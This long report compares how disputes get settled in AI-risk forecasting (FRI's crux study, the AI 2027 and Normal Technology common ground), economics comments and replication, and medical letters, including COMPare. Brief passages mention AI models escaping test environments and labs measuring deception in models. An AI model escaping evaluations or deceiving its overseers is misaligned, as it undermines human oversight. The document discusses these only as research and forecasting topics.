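Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a nearly perfect crux with two invented people, Alice and Bob. Alice gives a 1% chance of extinction and Bob gives 40%. Both think extinction is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and less than 1% likely otherwise, but Alice gives such growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. They would almost agree once they knew whether the growth had happened. In the actual study, participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, asked for forecasts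 on the most promising, and found none that came close to this example.

### What would change each side's mind

For both groups, the most informative question due by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the concerned group, these people were five named alignment researchers. If at least three of them halved their risk estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6%, but the median sceptic's would not change. The answer to this question was expected to widen the typical gap by about 10%.

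Sceptics wanted to see dangerous abilities demonstrated. If METR found them, the median sceptic would have raised their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%, but sceptics gave that finding only a 1% chance, while the concerned group gave it 25%. Some popular topics were irrelevant to the median member of either group, such as whether the American economy would grow by 4% a year or whether the government would require tests before a model's release.

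Participants also disagreed about what some events would mean. Ten thought that world economic growth of more than 15% in a single year before 2070 would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four saw no effect. Some took such growth as a sign that people could control powerful AI, and others as a sign that dangerous AI was coming. Two people could argue about whether the growth will happen without noticing that they would draw opposite conclusions from it.

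The groups were much closer on the distant future, so much of their dispute was about when things would go wrong. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance and the concerned group a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable.

The answers about hypothetical events were fragile. In a ten-minute forecast, the median concerned participant put the risk at 37% if AIs killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030. When the group spent about an hour on a version of the same question, the median was 17%, lower than their estimate when they weren't asked to assume such incidents. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that there is no evidence that anyone can forecast technology well over such long periods.

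### The forecasts since 2023

These opinions come from 22 people in the months after GPT‑4 came out and are weak evidence of what either camp believes now. Most of the short-term questions have a 2030 deadline. A question can resolve "yes" before its deadline, but generally not "no", and it is unclear whether any has resolved early.

The METR question shows why it may be difficult to resolve one of these questions early. It requires an evaluator to conclude that models have all three abilities outside a test. An escape from a test environment doesn't establish that alone, even though the escapes labs have disclosed sound like the evidence the sceptics were waiting for.

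FRI's researchers have since published a journal article on the study. *CruxBench* (2026), a paper on a benchmark of information discovery, lists the article as appearing in *Risk Analysis* in 2025. The researchers expect the 2030 results to show which group was better at short-term forecasts, but they leave open how much that should affect trust in that group's forecast for 2100.

### What the authors of two rival essays agreed on

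A less formal exercise began in April 2025, when Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progress accelerates sharply once AI systems automate AI research. The same month, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI's effects would spread gradually, like those of electricity and the internet. The two groups answered each other in essays, and MacKenzie's *Live Debate* announced a public debate between Lifland and Kapoor for 6 May.

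In July 2025, members of the AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology camps spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future, and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, then drafted a statement of their shared views, and the others rewrote it until it represented what they thought. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), which the magazine Asterisk published in November, lists 11 points of agreement.

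Both camps thought AI might match human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, yet still be unreliable at booking a flight at the end of 2029. They agreed that alignment was unsolved, that AI shouldn't control critical systems, and that independent auditors should assess models during and after training. They also agreed that "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can do, at least as well as they can, would not be a normal technology if it arrived within a decade. The *AI 2027* camp thought it probably would, with median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor didn't expect it soon, because they thought building it would require slow feedback from the real world.

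That conditional agreement is the most useful part of the statement because it shows that the two camps disagree much more about whether strong AGI is coming soon than about what it would mean. Their essays had made this hard to see. Legislators can also use the policy points without choosing a side.

Many of the shared forecasts are only claims that something is "possible" or wouldn't be surprising, so they are easy to agree to and unlikely to turn out wrong. FRI's participants had to give numbers, so readers can see how far apart they were and what evidence each said would matter.

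Just mapping the arguments may not require this much work. *Why They Disagree* (2025) describes a method for extracting the main points of dispute from what AI's proponents and critics said on a podcast, and argues that this shows bystanders much of the same disagreement. The method can't supply the forecasts FRI collected, though, because people seldom volunteer how much each possible result would change their minds.

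### Disputes that labs could settle in weeks

Both exercises found little near-term evidence that would distinguish between the two sides' views. By contrast, labs that disagree about a measured rate or a safety method can run a test within weeks, and the test may bear directly on the claim.

Suppose a lab is 90% sure that its training method halves deception, and a rival gives this a 30% chance. They agree on a test that the method will pass 85% of the time if it works and 10% of the time if it doesn't. After seeing the result, each can use Bayes' rule to update its belief.

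| | Lab making the claim | Rival | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 90% | 30% | 60 points |
| After a pass | 98.7% | 78.5% | 20.2 points |
| After a failure | 60% | 6.7% | 53.3 points |

The lab puts the probability of a pass at 77.5%, and the rival puts it at 32.5%. FRI's method combines these into about 56%. The expected gap after the test is about 35 points, so one test should remove roughly 42% of the disagreement, compared with 5% for FRI's best crux. The example assumes that both labs trust the test equally, which is usually the hardest thing to arrange.

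One issue dividing *AI 2027* from *AI as Normal Technology* has already had a quick test, though not a joint one. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the research questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an AI agent with six days and $3,000 of API credit. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would. The agents did all the engineering without help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

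Narayanan was also an author, but nobody from *AI 2027* was. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. A sceptic could also object that two papers are very few, or that a better set-up would have stopped the agents from leaving more than half of their API budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues partly answered these objections by repeating one of the tests with another company's model and software, which failed in similar ways. They also released the reviews and planned to test newer models. But nobody from *AI 2027* agreed beforehand that the test was fair or what score would count against the forecast, so the result puts little pressure on them to change it.

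No two AI labs are known to have run an adversarial collaboration on a technical claim, though two could have done so privately. OpenAI and Anthropic came closest in 2025, when they tested each other's models, but each lab designed its own tests and they made no joint predictions.

Agreeing on the test would probably take longer than running it. FRI's scoring could shorten the negotiation. For each proposed test, each lab would write down how likely it thinks a pass is and what it would believe after a pass or a failure. The labs could then drop the tests that neither expects to learn from. They would also find out, before spending any money, whether they interpret a pass in opposite ways, as FRI's participants did with economic growth.

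## Economics: comments, replies and mass re-analysis

An adversarial collaboration needs two willing sides, but a journal can set rules for criticism that apply even when the sides won't work together. The *American Economic Review* (AER), a leading economics journal, has long published comments, which are papers that criticise one earlier paper. Its rules combine pre-circulation with a formal reply.

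### The journal's procedure

The American Economic Review's *Editorial Policy* lets an editor reject a comment outright or send it to the original author for review, usually along with other reviewers. If the original author writes a reply, the journal sends it to the commenter and generally to other reviewers. Authors have no automatic right to reply, and the editor accepts a reply only if it discusses the substance of the dispute. Each side therefore sees the other's text before publication, but the editor decides what to publish.

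Reviewers know who wrote the comment, so critics can't hide their names from the people they criticise. Critics also tend to be junior to the original authors. Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer (2023), in *Is Economics Self-Correcting?*, studied every comment the journal published from 2010 to 2020. On average, critics were 9 years past their doctorates and had 1.4 papers in the top five journals, while the original authors were 15 years past theirs and had 6. Psychologists worried about the same imbalance of power when Kahneman proposed that replicators should have to consult the original authors.

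In January 2025 the American Economic Association (AEA), which publishes the journal, adopted new guidelines for comments. According to the AEA's *Comments on Articles Published in the AER*, the guidelines are meant to limit the resources spent on formal comments while leaving a path for new information. A formal comment must make a substantial contribution of general interest. The editor may offer to post lesser contributions on the original article's web page as an "e-comment", an "e-reply" or an "e-amendment" that the critics and the original authors write together. The association also closed a feature that let members post informal comments on some of its other journals, because members had posted only two in 2024.

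### Why comments became rare

In the 1980s and into the 1990s, more than 10% of the papers in the AER were comments. By 2020 the share had fallen to 2% or 3%. Ankel-Peters and colleagues asked everyone who had edited the journal since 1985 why. All of them answered, and none recalled an explicit change of policy, so they looked for reasons elsewhere:

- Orley Ashenfelter thought comments were tedious to review and earned authors less credit in tenure decisions.
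- Ben Bernanke was a little surprised by the decline, since the association's journals had more space than before, and suggested that authors now expand their comments into full papers.
- Robert Moffitt thought critics wanted to avoid months of argument with the original authors and preferred to write a new paper that criticised the old one in passing.
- Pinelopi Goldberg suggested that papers had become longer and more rigorous, and so left fewer questions open.

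Esther Duflo said the journal accepted comments that overturn results in very influential papers or contribute a new method. The significance criterion in the proposed conference track for refutations is the same kind of filter.

Ashenfelter's and Moffitt's explanations both concern the critic's incentives. If they are right, the formal reply deters some criticism, because a critic who expects a hostile reply and months of extra work may decide not to write a comment. But these are the editors' impressions, and nobody has tested them.

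### How often other researchers cite a comment

Ankel-Peters and colleagues found 56 comments on 53 original papers. The original authors replied to 37 of the comments. After a comment appeared, other researchers cited the original 74 times a year on average and the comment 7 times.

To compare the two within each dispute, Ankel-Peters and colleagues used a citation ratio:

Citation ratio = the comment's citations per year ÷ the original's citations per year, both counted from the comment's publication

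If everyone who cited an original also cited the comment on it, the ratio of the comment's citations to the original's would be about 100%. The average was 14%, half of the comments were below 11%, and none exceeded 40%. The average ratio is higher than 7 ÷ 74, or about 9%, because it gives every dispute equal weight. Suppose one comment gets 3 citations a year against 10 for its original, and another gets 6 against 200. The ratios are 30% and 3%, which average 16.5%, but together the comments receive only 4% as many citations as the originals. The comments with the highest ratios in the study were on papers that few people cited.

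Specialists didn't do much better. Ankel-Peters and colleagues also looked at the AER and two sister journals that publish surveys of the field, where they expected authors to cite with care. Articles there cited the criticised papers 205 times, and also cited the comment in 41 of those cases. The original authors cited their own criticised work in 190 later papers and mentioned the comment in 22.

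Criticism didn't visibly reduce citations of the originals either. In 46 of the 56 disputes, the original received more citations per year after the comment than before. This alone proves little, since citations of a successful paper usually grow for years, but the 20 most-cited originals also followed much the same path as other papers from the same journal issues. Of 40 originals tested, 23 had a statistically significant break in their citation trend, but only five then had a significant decline in citations. Ankel-Peters and colleagues call this at most a weak signal of correction.

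To check whether many of the comments were too minor to matter, the three researchers read every dispute and judged whether anyone citing the original ought to cite the comment too. They asked the people involved the same question in a survey, and 119 of the 209 they contacted took part. Critics were far more likely than original authors to say yes, and the researchers' own ratings were closer to the critics'. But even among comments that the original authors thought deserved a citation at least sometimes, most had ratios of around 10% or less.

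The survey also covered relations between the two sides. Nearly everyone described the contact as positive or neutral when the original authors hadn't replied, but a considerable share on both sides was unhappy when they had. One critic reported that relations soured "when the nature of our criticism became clear". One original author complained that the critics had privately shared many results, some of them favourable to the original, and then published only the most negative. Exchanging drafts under a journal's supervision evidently didn't guarantee good relations, although the disputes that led to replies may have been more serious.

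The citation counts could still have missed some corrections. A few of the original papers drew a comment within two years and were hardly cited afterwards, so economists may have quietly dropped them. That explanation is hard to defend for the famous papers.

### A larger study with matched papers

Coupé and Reed (2022), in *Do Negative Replications Affect Citations?*, used a larger sample and a more formal comparison. They started with 204 economics papers that researchers had re-examined in a peer-reviewed journal. The re-examiners judged that 111 of the results (54%) failed, 41 held up, and the rest were mixed.

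They then searched about 112,000 other papers for ones with nearly the same citation history up to the year the replication came out. They measured the mismatch between a replicated paper and a possible match by adding up the differences for each year:

Total difference = Σₜ |match's citations in year *t* − replicated paper's citations in year *t*|

In their example, a replicated paper received 2, 5 and 8 citations in three years. Paper A received 1, 4 and 10, and paper B received 2, 6 and 7. All three have 15 in total, but A's yearly differences from the replicated paper add up to 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 and B's add up to 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, so B is the better match. The strictest rule allowed a total difference of at most 1, which left 74 replicated papers. A looser rule that allowed bigger differences for highly cited papers left 103.

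Coupé and Reed compared each replicated paper's citations with those of its matches, then tested whether papers that had failed to replicate did worse in this comparison than the other replicated papers. They found no evidence of a citation penalty. In their preferred analysis, estimates of the effect of a failed replication over the next three years ranged from a loss of 0.4 citations a year to a gain of 1.7, and the only statistically significant estimate was a gain.

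The two studies complement each other. Close matches are easiest to find for obscure papers, and the typical replicated paper in Coupé and Reed's matched samples had only about five to eight citations when its replication appeared. Ankel-Peters and colleagues used a cruder method but studied influential papers. Coupé and Reed also warn that they could have missed a small penalty.

Other research they review suggests that readers do respond to a stronger warning. Two studies of biomedicine estimated that retraction, a journal's formal withdrawal of a paper, reduced yearly citations by 65% to 69%. Retracted papers usually have worse faults than criticised ones, so the comparison isn't exact. But anyone who looks up a retracted paper is likely to see the notice, whereas a comment is a separate article that readers have to find. After seeing an earlier version of the Ankel-Peters study, the AER's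 editor told the team that the journal would link new comments from the original paper's web page.

### Agreed errors, disputed conclusion

Anthony Heyes and Soodeh Saberian reported in 2019 that American immigration judges granted asylum less often on hotter days. Spamann (2022), in *Comment on "Temperature and Decisions"*, attributed this result to errors in the code and data and to the choice of sample. Correcting the errors cut the estimate by two-thirds and left it statistically indistinguishable from zero. When Spamann extended the data from 2000–2004 to 1990–2019, the estimate changed sign. In their published reply, Heyes and Saberian conceded errors but did not concede the conclusion.

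The journal, a sister of the AER, printed a response in the same issue. In *Correction to "Temperature and Decisions"*, Heyes and Saberian (2022) corrected errors but described their main results as "qualitatively unchanged". Readers could see both positions but would have needed to work through the data to choose between them.

David Roodman, an outside researcher, reviewed the case as a judge might in *Opinion on the Replication Debate over Heyes and Saberian (2019)* (2025) and sided with Spamann. According to Roodman's account, quoted in the blog post *Who cares when a research claim is found to be in error* (2025), Heyes and Saberian conceded that fixing the errors mostly erased their finding. But they argued that they should have left out applicants from China, a quarter of the sample, and that the effect returned without them. Kahneman and Treisman had noticed that they, too, could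 easily explain away results they disliked.

Roodman acted much like an arbiter, although nobody had appointed him and neither side had agreed to accept his verdict, which came three years after the exchange. Still, he gave readers a reasoned opinion from outside the dispute, which a comment and a reply can't provide.

### The settler mortality dispute

The AER's best-known recent dispute concerns a 2001 paper by Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson on why some former colonies are richer than others. They argued that secure property rights and similar institutions cause prosperity. A simple comparison of countries can't establish this, because rich countries may also find it easier to build good institutions. The three economists therefore looked for something in the past that had influenced institutions but had no other effect on incomes today. They chose the death rates of early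 European settlers:

Settler deaths → European settlement → early institutions → present institutions → present income

If the first links hold, researchers can use the differences in institutions that trace back to settler deaths to estimate the effect of institutions on income. The method is unreliable if death rates predict institutions only weakly.

David Albouy's comment in the AER (2012) disputed the death rates. *Seeking Scientific Consensus* (Buchner, Rose and colleagues, 2026) summarises the exchange. For 36 of the 64 countries, the original authors had no local figure and borrowed one from a country with a similar disease environment. Albouy noted that they had apparently applied rates from western Mali to six other countries, including Angola and Uganda, though rates among those countries' neighbours differed by a factor of 25. He also objected that many figures came from soldiers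 on campaign or African labourers, who faced different risks from settlers. Once he dropped the borrowed figures and adjusted for these groups, death rates no longer reliably predicted institutions in most versions of the analysis.

Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson answered in the same issue. They acknowledged the concerns about the data but called Albouy's changes too restrictive. They justified the borrowed figures country by country and argued that the results for the smaller sample depended on one extreme case, Gambia. When they left Gambia out or capped the highest death rates, their estimates were similar to the originals.

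| Question | Albouy | Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson |
|---|---|---|
| Are there problems with the death rates? | Yes, and they are often severe | Some, but the figures are still usable |
| Should the 36 countries with borrowed rates stay in? | No | Yes, because comparable evidence exists for them |
| Does the type of source matter? | Yes, campaigns and labourers need separate treatment | Less than Albouy suggests |
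| Does the main finding survive? | The evidence can't separate institutions from geography, climate and culture | Yes, the "big picture" is intact |

The two sides had known each other's arguments for years. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson wrote a response to an earlier version of Albouy's critique in 2005, and Albouy used death rates from that response in the published comment. Early contact gave Albouy better data, but after seven years the two sides still disagreed about how to use the data.

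In spring 2024, Buchner and colleagues asked other experts who was right. They invited 3,022 researchers, most of whom had cited one of the three papers. Of these, 309 took part, and another 43 joined through mailing lists. The respondents read neutral summaries and placed themselves on a scale from −10 (full agreement with the original authors) to +10 (full agreement with Albouy). About 51% leaned towards Albouy, 38% towards the original authors, and 11% were neutral. The average was 0.76, close to neutral, but individual answers covered the whole scale.

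Respondents knew the original paper much better than the comment or the reply, which fits the citation figures. Those who already knew the papers found Albouy's comment more convincing than the original or the reply. Only about one in ten of the people invited by name took part, and critics of the original may have been more willing to respond. Ankel-Peters was an author of both this survey and the citation study, so the two aren't fully independent evidence that comments fail to settle disputes.

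The public heard a more confident version that October, when Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson won the Nobel prize in economics and the committee credited their work with "solid evidence for a causal effect" of institutions on prosperity. The surveyed experts agreed much more with the broad idea that institutions matter than with the evidence from settler deaths. Buchner and colleagues compare the case with other unresolved replication debates, including one about deworming. They argue that when experts dispute the method, there is no independent standard for deciding who applied it correctly.

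### The Institute for Replication

The Institute for Replication, led by the economist Abel Brodeur at the University of Ottawa, checks papers in bulk instead of waiting for a critic to object to one. Some researchers volunteer through its board. Others join "replication games", one-day events at which small teams start re-analysing a recent paper. Three weeks before the event, the institute offers each team about five papers from the team's field. By late 2025 more than 3,500 people had taken part in 80 of these events.

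The institute tells teams that their aim is to test a result, not to overturn it. This only partly guards against selective reporting by critics, in which a team tries many analyses and presents those where the original result fails. Nearly every team that wrote a plan in advance departed from it, because team members couldn't tell what was possible until they had examined the data. Brodeur and colleagues therefore treat none of the re-analyses as preregistered.

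They describe these rules for contact with the original authors:

1. Brodeur or another board member reviews the finished report, mainly for its tone and structure.
2. The institute sends it to the original authors, and reminds them after a few months if they don't answer.
3. The team may revise its report in light of the answer, and the authors may then revise their answer.
4. The institute releases the report and any answer together. If the authors never respond, it releases the report after six months.

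Teams may stay anonymous, and about 11% did. The original authors can correct mistakes but can't stop publication. Six months is far longer than the week Kaufman suggested for forum posts, and would be too long for a claim about an AI model that its developer may soon replace. The institute also publishes reports that confirm a paper, which a journal looking for striking comments would probably reject.

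*Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reported on the first 110 papers re-analysed. About 95% of the authors contacted responded. Of those, 59% sent informal feedback, 30% wrote a formal response, and 11% sent only a brief note or said they couldn't respond. Around two-thirds of the teams said contact with the authors had improved their report, often because the authors explained a variable or supplied data. This is some of the most direct evidence that sending critiques to authors before publication improves them, although it rests on the critics' own judgement and doesn't count the errors removed.

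Some disagreement remained for 23% of the papers and for over 75% of those whose authors wrote a formal reply, so authors mostly used the formal reply when private discussion had failed. The two sides always ended up agreeing on whether a coding error existed, but sometimes disagreed on how much it mattered. Brodeur did most of the classification, and authors who sent a short, polite note may have had objections they didn't mention.

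Brodeur and colleagues suggest that there was generally little hostility because most results held up, the institute passed messages between the two sides, and authors may feel less singled out when hundreds of colleagues face the same check.

### What the re-analyses found

The 110 papers, 79 in economics and 31 in political science, appeared in 2022 and 2023 in 12 leading journals that require authors to share data and code. The teams tried to reproduce the published numbers from the authors' files and then ran robustness checks.

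| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Published claims that teams could reproduce with the authors' files | More than 85% |
| Significant estimates that stayed significant in the same direction | 72% |
| The same, when teams measured the outcome differently | 45% |
| The same, when teams changed the explanatory variable | 78% |
| Insignificant estimates that stayed insignificant | 89% |
| Median size of the new estimate, compared with the original | 99% |
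| Papers with coding errors | About 25% |

More than a quarter of significant estimates failed although the median effect hardly changed, partly because many original results only just qualified as significant. By convention, an estimate is significant if it is at least 1.96 times its standard error (a measure of its uncertainty). An estimate at 2.1 times its standard error stops being significant if the standard error grows by 8%, even if the effect stays the same. The original papers had a cluster of results just above 1.96 that was absent from the re-analyses. Brodeur and colleagues read the cluster as strong evidence that authors or journals had favoured significant results.

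Only three of the papers with significant results lost significance in every re-analysed estimate. The sample probably makes the two fields look more robust than they are, since the journals were prominent and enforced their data rules. More experienced teams tended to find less robust results, so a group made up entirely of experts might have found more problems.

The coding errors deserve the most attention, because a successful reproduction can hide them. If a paper's code duplicates thousands of observations or mislabels who received a treatment, rerunning it still gives exactly the published numbers. Teams found errors of both kinds. Many errors didn't affect a paper's conclusions, but the 25% figure is probably an underestimate, because most authors hadn't shared their raw data and the code that cleaned it.

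### Data editors

The institute could check papers this way because their authors had posted a replication folder with the data and code. In the journals it studied, 59% of papers had one in 2014, and about 90% did from 2021 to 2023. Over the same period, some journals appointed a data editor, who enforces the sharing rules and tests whether the files reproduce the results before publication. Much of the increase at those journals came within a year of the appointment. The AER had required authors to share data since 2005, and the AEA appointed its data editor in 2018.

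A rule may achieve little if no one enforces it. The *Journal of Development Economics* also required authors to share their files, and Brodeur looked at all 75 papers in four 2022 volumes.

| What the authors provided | Papers |
|---|---|
| No folder, or a promise to share on request | 47 |
| A link to a folder | 14 |
| A statement that the data were confidential | 13 |
| Code, with instructions for obtaining the data | 1 |

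Brodeur then wrote to the 47 papers' authors, and seven supplied a folder. Some hadn't known about the rule. A few said they had sent their files to the journal and were surprised to learn it hadn't posted them.

Compulsory data and routine checks reached more papers than comments and replies did. A data editor checks every paper that the AER accepts, while comments made up only 2% or 3% of what it published in recent years. If the institute's figure applied to a journal with 100 papers, about 25 would contain coding errors, and two or three comments could expose only a small fraction of them. Checking before publication also lets authors fix the paper, so readers don't have to find a separate correction years later.

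The evidence for fewer errors is weaker than the evidence for better access. The count of folders shows that outsiders can now check more papers, but not that the papers contain fewer mistakes, and nobody randomly chose which journals got a data editor. Brodeur and colleagues think the new policies may partly explain the high reproduction rate, which contrasts with low rates in several earlier economics studies. They also cite research that found no link between a journal's data policy and selective reporting of significant results. A data editor who only confirms that the code produces the published table won't notice a mislabelled variable.

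Open data also can't replace arguments about judgement. Albouy and the original authors worked from the same death rates and disagreed about which ones to trust. But critics need the data to have such an argument. One critic in the Ankel-Peters survey couldn't identify all the errors in a paper until its data became public. Compulsory sharing therefore probably did more than the right to comment, partly because it made well-informed comments possible.

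An AI lab's equivalent of a replication folder would hold the saved transcripts, the grader's instructions and decisions, and the code that turned them into a published rate. With such a folder, readers of OpenAI's 2025 report on Claude could have checked whether grader errors explained most of the gap between the two companies' models. Some transcripts are too dangerous to publish, just as some economic data are too private, so a few outsiders would have to inspect those transcripts under restrictions. Labs also publish most of their safety results on their own websites, where no independent data editor can hold back a claim until it can be reproduced from the files.

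## Medicine: letters to the editor and authors' replies

Medical journals routinely publish criticism as short letters to the editor, and the original authors can usually reply alongside. Leading economics journals publish few comments, and those are often long. Medicine shows what formal replies achieve when they are an ordinary part of publishing.

### How much criticism journals publish

In *Post-publication critique at top-ranked journals across scientific disciplines* (2022), Hardwicke, Thibault and colleagues read the policies of the 15 top-ranked journals in each of 22 disciplines, 330 in all. Of these, 63% accepted criticism of papers they had published, as letters, longer commentaries or website comments. All 15 journals in clinical medicine did, compared with seven in computer science, three in economics and business, and two in mathematics.

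They then sampled about 10 research papers from 2018 at each journal that accepted criticism, and checked whether each paper's web page linked to a critique. Only 39 of the 2,066 papers (1.9%) did. The share was 13% in clinical medicine and about 1% elsewhere, and none of the 70 computer science papers had a linked critique. This method misses critiques that a journal published but failed to link, and everything on blogs and social media, where much criticism of AI research appears. Critiques are nearly as rare in psychology journals as in computer science. In *How Do Psychology Journals Handle Postpublication Critique?*, Whamond, Vazire and colleagues (2025) found that 38% of prominent psychology journals invited criticism, and that only one of 101 papers sampled from those journals had received any.

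Medical journals also set the strictest limits on critics. Among those that stated limits, the median was 400 words and a deadline of four weeks after the paper's publication, compared with 1,000 words and 12 weeks across all disciplines. The *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) allowed 175 words and three weeks, and *The Lancet* 250 words and two weeks. A critic can name a flaw in 175 words but can hardly present a re-analysis. Of the 58 critiques that Hardwicke and colleagues found, 51 contained no new data or analysis. Word limits were probably not the only reason, since only eight of the 58 concerned a paper whose authors offered the data, even if only on request.

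### How authors reply

The original authors replied to 44 of the 58 critiques, and in 41 of those replies they said their conclusions were unchanged. Four replies included a new analysis and two included new data. Two critiques led to a published correction.

Hardwicke and colleagues didn't judge whether the replies were justified, so the authors may often have been right. But when nearly every author stands firm, a reader learns very little from seeing one do so. In an invented example, half of all criticisms overturn a paper's conclusion. Authors stand by the conclusion 90% of the time when the criticism is right and 98% of the time when it is wrong, so they stand firm in 94% of replies, close to the real figure. A reader who sees a denial should lower their estimate of the chance that the critic is right from 50% to 48%. A concession would raise it to 83%. Readers therefore need to examine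 the arguments in the reply, or have someone do it for them.

*Adequacy of authors' replies to criticism raised in electronic letters* (Gøtzsche, Delamothe and colleagues, 2010) examined 350 research papers in the *BMJ*, a British medical journal that posts readers' comments online as "rapid responses". The researchers counted a criticism as substantive if it identified a problem that could invalidate the research or make it less reliable. Two editors rated how severe each criticism was, and both the editors and the critics rated how fully the authors had answered it.

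Readers raised substantive criticisms of 105 papers (30%), and the authors answered in 47 cases (45%). Severe criticisms were no more likely than mild ones to get an answer, and the answers they got were no better. On a scale that apparently ran from 1 for "fully addressed" to 3 for "not addressed", the editors gave the replies an average of 1.4 and the critics gave them 2.3. Neither group was neutral, since critics seldom feel fully answered and editors may be protective of papers their journal chose to publish.

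Only 19% of these criticisms reached the printed journal, according to Kastner, Menon and colleagues (2013) in *What do letters to the editor publish about randomized controlled trials?* BMJ's current guidance, *Rapid responses*, describes answering substantive criticism as an academic duty, but nobody appears to have repeated the study to see whether more authors now reply.

Authors sometimes respond well to poor criticism. *Letters to the editor in response to studies of guns* (Wiebe, Flynn and Branas, 2017) analysed 24 letters about research on keeping a gun at home. Seven contained no scientific discussion, compared with five of 57 letters on other subjects in the same journals. Four of the gun letters attacked the researchers' character. All six replies from the original authors stuck to the science and addressed the points raised. However, Wiebe and Branas had each written replies of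 this kind, so they were partly assessing their own work.

### What COMPare checked

These studies can't show how journals treat correct criticism, because they include only published critiques of uneven quality. The COMPare project, run mainly from Oxford, dealt with this by checking a complete set of papers for one kind of checkable fault and sending the journal a letter each time it found one.

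The fault concerned outcomes, the things a clinical trial measures, such as deaths or blood pressure. Researchers are supposed to list them publicly before the trial starts and to say which are primary, meaning the ones the trial mainly exists to measure. Otherwise they could measure many outcomes and report those that came out well. If a drug does nothing and a trial measures 12 unrelated outcomes, the chance that at least one looks statistically significant at the usual 5% level is:

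1 − 0.95¹² = 46%

Outcomes in a real trial tend to be related, which lowers the figure, but the trials COMPare examined had about 12 secondary outcomes on average. CONSORT, a widely endorsed set of reporting guidelines, allows researchers to change their outcomes after the trial has begun as long as they report and explain the change in the paper.

In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. For each trial, a researcher looked for a protocol written before the trial began, or used the public registry entry if there was none. The researcher then searched the paper and its appendices for every outcome listed. A second researcher checked the work and a senior colleague repeated it. Each trial took between one and seven hours. The team counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the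 paper declared the change. It followed the same rule in its own study, declaring two outcomes it had added.

The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added an average of 5.4 outcomes each without labelling them as new. In all, 58 trials (87%) had at least one undeclared discrepancy.

The 87% is the share of trials that failed the check, and a single missing secondary outcome was enough to fail. The team didn't test whether the discrepancies changed any result, so the figure isn't the share of trials with a wrong conclusion. Discrepancies can matter, though. Goldacre and colleagues cite a review in which eight studies examined the effect of switching outcomes, and it favoured statistically significant results in half of the trials.

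### What happened to the letters

The team wrote letters from a template to fit each journal's word limit and submitted them before the deadline. The letters listed discrepancies, with no comment on the authors' motives or the possible harm to patients. The team also put its full assessment of every trial online.

| Journal | Trials checked | Letters sent | Letters published | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
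| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 | 5 online, 2 of them also in print | None online |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 2 | 2, online only | None |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 11 | 0 | |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 20 | 16, in print | 150 days |
| *NEJM* | 22 | 20 | 0 | |
| Total | 67 | 58 | 23 (40%) | 104 days |

Whether a letter was published depended almost entirely on the journal. Three journals published 23 of the 27 letters they received, and the other two published none of 31, although the letters were similar and described the same kind of fault. The overall publication rate of 40% is therefore a poor estimate of a critic's chances at any one journal.

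COMPare also gives a rough error rate for the critiques. The team identified 756 discrepancies, and feedback from authors and editors exposed two mistakes, or 0.3%. Both times, the team had missed an outcome that the paper reported in different words. The true rate may be higher, because most authors never responded and Goldacre's team itself decided which objections were valid. Still, the team published every assessment, so people with a strong motive to find mistakes could check them.

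The team had no stake in the treatments, which is unusual for critics. It did have ties to the journals. All its senior members had published in at least one of them, and two had worked with the *BMJ* on a transparency campaign.

### The editors' objections

All five journals were on CONSORT's public list of endorsers, but *NEJM*'s editors told the team that they had never required authors to comply, and that interested readers could compare a paper with its protocol and registry entry themselves. Both *NEJM* and *JAMA* said they lacked the space to report every outcome. This is hard to reconcile with the unplanned outcomes their papers did report, about three per trial in *NEJM* and four in *JAMA*.

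*JAMA*'s editors complained that the letters were repetitive and gave numbers of outcomes without naming them. The complaint was reasonable, but the journal's word limit had stopped the team from including every detail. The team cut the repetition from its later letters and named each misreported outcome, but *JAMA* didn't publish those either.

*NEJM* didn't answer the team's specific findings directly, but gave journalists a document listing six supposed mistakes in the team's assessment of a hepatitis C trial. Goldacre and colleagues argue that the editors were wrong on all six. For example, one planned outcome was whether patients were free of the virus four weeks after treatment ended. The editors said the paper had reported this, but the result they cited was from the fourth week of a 12-week treatment.

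The dispute with *Annals* went furthest. Its editors published an unsigned critique of COMPare, arguing that planned outcomes can turn out to be badly chosen and that registry entries are often vague or out of date. Both can be true, but CONSORT already lets researchers change badly chosen outcomes if they declare the change. The editors preferred to rely on protocols, but none of the five *Annals* trials had a public protocol from before it began. The editors posted a warning under four of the five letters, telling readers not to trust COMPare's assessments and adding that the comments didn't merit a response. After that, no *Annals* author discussed whether the outcomes had been reported correctly. The editors later said they hadn't meant to discourage replies.

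In April 2016 *Annals* began requiring authors to submit protocols for publication with their trials. The requirement would have made COMPare's work much easier, but the journal told reporters it had planned the change before the letters arrived. Editors in such disputes have a conflict of interest, because a letter about a fault they should have caught is also a criticism of them.

### The authors' objections

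Twenty teams of authors replied to the 23 published letters. A second paper titled *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) analyses the replies and finds inaccurate or problematic statements in nearly all of them, along with several recurring arguments.

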